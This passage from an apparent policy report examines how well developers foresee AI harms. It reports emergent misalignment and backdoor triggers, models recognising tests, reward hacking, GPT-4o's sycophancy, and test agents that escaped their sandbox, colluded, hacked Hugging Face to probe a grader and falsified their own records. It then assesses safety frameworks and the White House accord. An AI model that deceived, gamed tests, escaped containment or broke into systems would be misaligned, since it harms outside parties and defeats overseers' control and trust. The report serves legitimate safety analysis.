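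The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning ones hostile to human interests, about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was much lower on a wider set of questions.

In comparison experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misbehave on other subjects. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misbehaviour, and what the examples imply about an assistant that would write such code seems to matter. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. That model misbehaved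 on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Later work supports an explanation along these lines. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports a pattern of activity inside such models that the researchers linked to morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on bad code apparently makes the model imitate the sort of character who would write it, and who would also behave badly in other ways. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the effect.

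*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports a similar effect under more realistic conditions. Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming exercises and then trained it on exercises that rewarded cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved deceptively in unrelated tests and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, most of this wider misbehaviour did not appear.

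These explanations help developers watch for the internal pattern, but they came after the unexpected behaviour appeared. Somebody reviewing Betley's 6,000 examples in advance would have expected a model that wrote bad code and had little reason to ask it about world government. A developer who changes a model for one purpose therefore has to test it again for everything else, including behaviour with no obvious connection to the change.

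### Models can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently during a test, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. Nobody has to program it to do this. Its training text includes many exams and descriptions of AI experiments, and tests often look artificial, so the model may recognise when it is being tested.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

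This shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked to, but not that it considered whether it was being tested while taking one. Williams and colleagues therefore also examined the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in tests for deception and cheating, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. These figures would not include cases where the model suspected a test but did not mention it.

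Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models, not just OpenAI's, to distinguish tests from real use. They warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

More testing does not solve this problem, because the rule of three works only if the test resembles real use. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test, running another three billion such prompts will measure precisely how it behaves when tested, but not how it will behave after release.

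### Effects that need a crowd

Discovering some of a model's abilities takes more people than a company employs. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak quotes Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei recalled that the team was surprised to find that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, and learned only from a user's tweet after the release that it could also build websites in JavaScript. He concluded that some abilities are discovered only after a developer releases a model to a million people.

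Users also find uses for models that nobody planned. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found they could steer the game onto any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

Other effects appear only when many people use a system. Suppose a motorway closes and an AI assistant recommends a quiet road through a village. This is good advice for one driver, but if 20,000 drivers get it within an hour, the road jams and an ambulance cannot reach the village. A tester who checked the assistant's answers one at a time would mark every one correct.

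Two systems can also produce a result together that neither would produce alone. Suppose two booksellers let programs set their prices. The first always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, to win the sale. The second always charges 27 per cent more, because it has no copy in stock and would have to buy one from the first. Each rule makes sense, but together they raise the price by about 26 per cent a round, and after 30 rounds a £20 book costs more than £19,000. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen watched two sellers on Amazon do almost exactly this, until a book about flies was priced at over $23 million.

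Each bookseller's pricing program would have passed a test on its own. A laboratory can test many programs together, but it has to guess which ones will interact after release and what task each will be given. Language models that act for their users make this harder because they can respond to one another in many more ways than by changing a price.

### What developers can predict well

Forecasts are most reliable when the new model resembles the last one and people use it in similar ways. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, relied on this similarity to predict how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave. They took real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and after the release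 they counted the same kinds in real conversations.

The method covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. On the types of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible, it got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

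For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on the whole than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They blame most of this error on differences between the simulation and the actual product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences.

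Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it. When the team later applied their method to that release, an automated search of the simulated replies found it. This is encouraging because the search did not require anyone to think of the behaviour in advance. But this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it by then.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts of the same kind. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of which of two models would misbehave more were correct about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

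Simulating a new model's responses to old conversations is less useful for predicting rare disasters and problems that arise from new uses. Old conversations may never prompt a model to misuse a tool that its predecessor did not have. And if a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a one in ten chance of including such a failure. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have ten a day on average.

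## Were the failures of 2025 and 2026 foreseen, and did any promise cover them?

Four questions are worth asking about any AI failure: had anyone predicted it, did a promise cover it, who noticed it, and what did the company then do? OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good first case because the company published an unusually frank account of its mistakes.

The update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

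OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users had given a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Researchers already knew about this tendency. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that training a model on their preferences can make it sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter. But OpenAI's pre-launch checks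 did not include a test for sycophancy.

The checks OpenAI did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

It is hard to judge how wrong the decision was at the time, because OpenAI didn't say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If this happened often, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. The missing test is harder to excuse, since OpenAI had written that its models should not flatter people but did not measure whether the new version did. Nobody seems to have foreseen that this particular set of changes would cause trouble, but warnings about the harm itself mostly went unheeded.

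No promise to a government clearly covered it. The White House promise on red-teaming applied to models more powerful than earlier ones, whereas this update mainly changed an existing model's manner. The Seoul commitments set thresholds only for severe risks. OpenAI's own safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered ways a malicious user might do harm, and the model was bad for people using it as intended.

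OpenAI noticed the problem quickly by watching early use and reading users' feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. They could do this because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. The company then promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

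### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to alter photographs with its chatbot, Grok. Users began asking Grok to undress women in other people's photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

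People had used "nudify" apps to do the same thing for years. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would partly undress women in photographs on request. In August the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, warned that xAI's image generator could easily be used to make fake nudes. xAI had evidently thought of the problem too, because its terms of use banned pornographic depictions of real people. The consequence was therefore foreseen, but it was arguably unintended, because xAI wanted a permissive product and may not have wanted these pictures.

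xAI had not made the promises that might have helped. In September 2024, several other companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had told the White House that they would test their models to prevent them from producing sexual images of people without their consent. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but its safety framework focused on weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI.

Victims and journalists noticed the images within days. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. About a week later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, several governments had opened investigations or blocked Grok. Reuters reported in February that its journalists could still get Grok to produce such images, even after telling it that the people in them had not consented.

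### The Hugging Face breach

Developers now also have to worry about what a model might do during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it never intended to release. It ran the models as agents, which could take actions on a computer by themselves, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

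OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack.

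Some of the tasks in the hacking test were impossible by mistake, and the agents on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they found out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated marker would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the marker. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first evening and passed.

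Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* five things she was wrong about when she arrived at OpenAI, although she already knew that an attack had taken place. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected large teams, agents that would risk failing their own task to help the others, or agents that researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained small falsifications of this kind.

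OpenAI had seen a small version of the attack two years earlier, though it is hard to blame the company for not foreseeing the full one when a professional AI risk researcher could not picture it even after it had happened. The September 2024 system card for its o1 model (a published report on the model's tests) describes a hacking exercise that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model found a mistake in the settings of the test environment and used it to get the answer another way. Similarly, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant before the same basic fault did much more damage at Three Mile Island.

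Warnings also appeared in the two months before the breach. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident traces them to 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed files from the internet that it had no permitted way to reach. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. Within a week other agents were leaving one another notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around then a team at OpenAI saw some of what the agents were doing.

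On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the software service crashed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

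Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that in early July the managers in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Others in the company had seen agents using one in May. The scale and organisation of the attack were unforeseen, but from late May onwards OpenAI had warning of some kind of breakout and did not heed it.

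No promise fitted the case well. The White House text includes a commitment to test models' hacking skills, so OpenAI was doing the sort of thing it had promised when the harm occurred. The text does not cover the risk that a test may harm someone outside the company. Promises about pre-release steps also helped little, because OpenAI had no plans to release the research model. The company believes that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have caught the agents, but it was not using it in these tests.

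Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent system, but did not know whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when it was following up an alert about its own systems. The same day, it shut down the test and cut off the research environment's internet access. It told the public on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

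METR's investigation is a good sign for voluntary disclosure, but the company set its limits. Its scope excluded OpenAI's response to the incident and the events in May. The investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again.

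### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed another organisation's systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and the fourth in September. Anadolu Agency reported that the first three involved badly configured tests, going back to April. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had got beyond its test environment. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* also names Google among the companies that have reported models doing things during tests that their developers had not planned or had forbidden, though such behaviour need not involve a break-in.

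In September OpenAI made another disclosure, which DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*. DiMolfetta notes that former officials had warned in August that AI agents might break into government systems without anyone intending it. The warning came before the disclosure, but it would have helped only if OpenAI's agents had not already begun acting.

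A wrongly configured test is an ordinary mistake, and OpenAI's experience with o1 had shown in 2024 what a model might do with one, so this kind of incident was foreseeable. However, Anthropic's earliest cases came before the Hugging Face breach, so it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of ignoring the lesson of that breach. Any developer that made the same mistake after 21 July had much less of an excuse.

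The public learned of all these incidents from the developers themselves. This is to their credit, but it also means outsiders don't know how many similar incidents developers have missed or kept quiet.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, explicitly covers this kind of harm, but like OpenAI's new checks for sycophancy, it came after the harm had occurred. Under the accord, Mascellino reports, companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. On 3 December the White House announced that the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year to check whether their controls exist and work. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026).

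### A warning about encryption

In November 2026, people began to worry that AI models had become too good at mathematics. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. For two weeks, rumours circulated that an AI model had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems.

They were false. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers reporting results that an internal version of Claude had found. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way to attack two post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other three papers support the security of post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers calculated that the new attack would take far more computing power than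 existing attacks, which are already impractical.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for immediately accelerating the move to post-quantum encryption. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency based this call on discoveries AI companies had privately disclosed to it. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not name the companies. Hindustan Times also ran the Journal's story, as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

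That night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged all organisations to upgrade as soon as possible. But the NSA had also signed a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency. It said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters journalists could not reconcile the two positions, according to *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) in The National. The White House repeated the calmer position on 3 December, and CNA reports that it included the companies in this assessment.

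The two positions can both be right, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years an upgrade will take add up to more than the years until somebody can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs four years to upgrade. If an attack is 15 years away, the records are safe. If a discovery cuts that to nine years, nobody can read the records today, but any that a spy copies between now and the end of the upgrade will become readable while they are still sensitive, so the hospital should hurry.

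It is not publicly known whether AI has shortened the wait by that much, or what OpenAI has found, if anything. The Standard cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". If so, at least some of this research was deliberate, and only its possible effects on everyone else were unintended.

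Governments had foreseen that the old encryption would fail, but they expected quantum computers to be the cause. The US government published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and in June 2026 Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, instructed federal agencies on speeding up the switch. That preparation is now useful against a different threat. The NSA also wants organisations to build systems that let them quickly replace one encryption method with another, which is very close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. The main obstacle, which he would have recognised, is that some equipment has encryption that can't be replaced during its lifetime.

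In 2023 the leading companies promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and some companies have now done so before any known attack. This may be the best recent example of a voluntary commitment working as intended, but outsiders cannot tell how promptly the companies shared the information or whether they would have shared it without the promise.

### Two precautions that came first

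In May and July 2025, two developers added safeguards against a harm that had not happened. Both had made an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a named capability, named safeguards will be in place first. The level of capability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model could do this, but the model had improved enough that the company could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards, including programs that detect and block help with such weapons in conversations, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt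 of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had relaxed the security standard about a week earlier, so that the company no longer had to protect the weights from theft by some of its own employees.

OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that its upcoming models would reach the "High" level for biological risk in its safety framework, meaning they could help a novice cause severe harm. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. The company described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

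Robert Kehoe insisted that critics of leaded petrol prove harm before anyone restricted it. Anthropic and OpenAI did the opposite, adding safeguards to be kept until the companies could show they weren't needed. OpenAI had not done this three months earlier with GPT-4o, when it also had only weak evidence of a problem. An important difference is that the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had no procedure to trigger, whereas biological weapons had been on every list of AI dangers since 2023 and already had a threshold, a test and a set of safeguards prepared for them.

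Nobody knows whether either precaution prevented an attack. The models may have been less dangerous than their developers feared, or a would-be attacker may have given up after a few refusals. Both companies released their products on the day they announced the safeguards, so these decisions are little guide to what they would do if caution required a long delay.

Public cases are a biased sample. Averted harms leave little trace, while failures that hurt somebody tend to become news, so counting public cases would make foresight look worse than it is. Failures that nobody noticed, or that a company hid, are also missing, which biases the count in the other direction. The Hugging Face breach became public when it did because the victim detected and disclosed it.

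| Case | Had anyone predicted it? | Did a promise cover it? | Who noticed? | What did the company do? | Unforeseen or unheeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, in general; testers also felt uneasy | No clear promise | OpenAI and users, within days | Restored the old version; added tests | Mostly unheeded |
| Grok images, around January 2026 | Yes, repeatedly | Other companies had made one; xAI had not | Victims and journalists | Restricted the feature in stages | Unheeded |
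| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | A breakout, yes; an organised attack by hundreds of agents, apparently not | Only loosely | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Shut down the test and the research model; published a report | Form unforeseen; warnings from May unheeded |
| Test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed from July 2026 | In kind, yes | Not explicitly until the September accord | Developers disclosed them | Reported them; Anthropic and Meta signed the accord, as did Google | Foreseeable in kind; less excusable after 21 July |
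| Encryption discoveries, November and December 2026 | Yes, but mainly from quantum computers | Yes, the promise to share information | AI companies | Told the US government; urged upgrades | Neither so far; no known harm |
| Claude Opus 4 and biological risk, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, an if-then commitment | Anthropic, before release | Added safeguards without proof of danger | Foreseen and acted on |
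| ChatGPT agent and biological risk, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, an if-then commitment | OpenAI, before release | Added safeguards without proof of danger | Foreseen and acted on |

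## Do the promises cover harms that nobody has listed?

When Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions against biological weapons in 2025, they had decided long before which danger to look for and what to do about it. Their safety frameworks set out such decisions as if-then commitments, which do not require any response to a danger that nobody has listed.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, the developer also promises to delay the model's release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready.

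Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still agree on such a promise. Those who expect dangerous models next year would expect safeguards next year too, and those who think such models will never arrive would have to accept little more than the cost of some tests. Developers also learn what to prepare and roughly by when, so they can hire security staff before they need them. Governments can watch companies try different tests and safeguards, then write the ones that work into law. Karnofsky thought governments would eventually have to pass such laws, because he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

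### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons at two levels, for AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and for AI that could replace or greatly speed up large research teams. The lower weapons level concerns people with basic technical training, and the higher level concerns new kinds of weapon. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 belonged to the lower level.

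Anthropic starts with the risk that a well-funded group could use a model to develop a new chemical or biological weapon and cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The main obstacle is that very few people, perhaps hundreds, have the necessary expertise.

A model reaches the capability threshold when it can replace one of those specialists, so that a team with, say, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities could take a weapon from design to release without recruiting one. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do using only the best models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the one before, each might look only slightly more dangerous, and none would ever reach the threshold. Anthropic (2026) notes in its history of the policy that it revised this threshold in May to match the danger better.

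The developer must then evaluate the model, but nobody can run the ideal test. For the simpler threat of a novice making a known weapon, Karnofsky describes an experiment in which one group of determined amateurs with basic equipment tries to make and release the weapon with the model's help, while a second group tries without it. This would be far too dangerous, so developers use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism or, more often, questions about biology and chemistry. Because answering the questions is easier than building a weapon, a model that fails them probably can't replace an expert adviser, but a model that passes might not be able to either. Anthropic does not name the tests for its threshold, and writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them.

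Whatever other companies do, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those on Claude Opus 4 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. For the whole industry, it recommends that each developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become much more dangerous by using or stealing its model. This would probably require very strong security for the model's weights. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry-wide recommendation but writes that it cannot commit to doing so alone.

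Anthropic also judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, though some outsiders can question that judgement. The company publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have independent experts review the reports. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

Finally, frameworks contain exceptions. Some of Anthropic's further commitments apply only when it is confident that competing developers are doing the same. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model above a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. But if Anthropic could not introduce them immediately, it could take other steps to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime, and Anthropic decided what was acceptable.

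### What the lists leave out

The lists of dangers are short. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggested six capabilities that might deserve such promises. OpenAI's framework at the time tracked four categories of risk. Most developers concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some add AI that can automate AI research.

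Frameworks also leave out most harms below a certain scale. Anthropic's covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. The company deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. A framework like this would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's sexualised images, because it addresses different kinds of harm on a larger scale.

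The Hugging Face breach is harder to call an unlisted harm, since nearly every list includes hacking. But frameworks set a threshold for hacking so that a developer can measure a model's ability and decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI was measuring that ability when its agents got out, so the harm came from a step that frameworks treat as a precaution.

Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments are poorly suited to some dangers, especially those that build up through many small incidents. He thinks people may handle these better by reacting to them as they arise. Leaded petrol was a danger of this kind, because no single car or tank of fuel did enough harm to cross any sensible threshold.

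He also points out that many safeguards work against more than one danger. If a developer protects its model weights well, a thief can't use them even for a purpose that nobody has thought of. This is a good argument for strong security, but security does little to prevent harms that come from ordinary use, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users.

Anthropic expects its list to become outdated. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that language models were essentially chat programs when the company wrote its first policy in September 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. Each of these abilities brought new risks, and Anthropic expects more to follow.

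A developer could try to cover unlisted dangers with a much broader trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model ever showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and the post concludes that companies should act as if they had made the promise and pause now.

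This trigger would catch many dangers that nobody had named. But it would also go off when a model told a single lie in a laboratory exercise, and the developer would not know how to respond. According to the post, nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. A narrow trigger can come with a prepared response because its author knows what the danger is, but preparing one becomes harder as the trigger gets broader.

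### Clauses that could catch the rest

Some parts of a framework apply to any danger. Anthropic's Risk Reports, the most general of these, are supposed to assess the overall risk from the company's models and explain whether the benefits justify it. An outside reviewer could use such a report to ask about a danger the company left out, but might not think of one if they check only the report's arguments.

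Anthropic also plans to keep complete records of its important AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees or models. It calls this having "eyes on everything". Unlike a threshold, this search could find problems that nobody had described in advance. But the records would help only if whoever noticed a problem told the people in charge. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board took weeks to reach the managers responsible for incidents.

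Anthropic sets out plans like these mainly in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it describes the goals there as public ones that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. One plan, which concerns an already well-known danger, has a fairly clear test of success, which is that Anthropic's own staff should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The plan to examine Claude's general patterns of behaviour is more open-ended, but the policy's summary of it doesn't specify how unusual a finding must be before Anthropic acts on it.

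Anthropic's staff can report violations of the policy, and since early 2026 they have also been able to ask informally whether something is a violation. This helps with broken promises, but an employee who notices a harm the policy doesn't cover has no violation to report.

A developer can also add a danger to its list once somebody has noticed it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision is useful if the early cases of a new harm are small. It does not help the people harmed in those cases, and a company can also revise its policy to drop a danger from the list or weaken a safeguard.

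The G7 code asks developers to watch for incidents and emerging risks after release. This promise suits unlisted harms, but it is so general that a company could claim to keep it by having one person read complaints.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, scores each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers recorded their reasons for each score, with supporting quotations.

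Anthropic's framework came first with 34 per cent and Cohere's last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. If a company copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion, it would score 54 per cent. The results for the four parts of risk management were:

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
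| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including oversight and audits | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, such as by red-teaming without a fixed list of dangers. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system were also weak, since companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

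Some of the gaps are unrelated to the difficulty of predicting AI. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although other industries have used them for decades. Many companies also left important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who could stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it actually does. They scored whether a commitment was present but did not assess its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. A score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company handles 18 per cent of its risks. They also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison.

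A company may do more or less than its documents promise. OpenAI's search of simulated conversations found calculator hacking, whether or not any framework required the search. If none did, OpenAI could stop such searches without breaking a promise. The scores are also out of date for at least Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### The White House Accord, line by line

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits. In short, each company should have:

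1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and use, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways";
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks whether the controls work;
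4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies can add other precautions, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Some signatories were already doing parts of this or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

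The word "like" in the first layer keeps the list of dangers open, at least in principle. The clause on unintended access goes further because it covers any such access, whatever the cause. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the developer has failed to stop what it undertook to stop, whether the agent wanted to cheat, misunderstood an instruction, or acted for a reason nobody had imagined. A promise about an outcome can cover causes that nobody foresaw, but somebody still has to think of the outcome. In this case, the companies did so only after the summer's incidents.

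The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether the company has the right controls. Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI just before the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The safety tests might all have been working properly, and the auditor could have given OpenAI a perfect report, even though none of the tests measured sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem with the update.

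The accord's signatories write that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Connor Martin used to help the US Treasury negotiate national security agreements with companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. He finds "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

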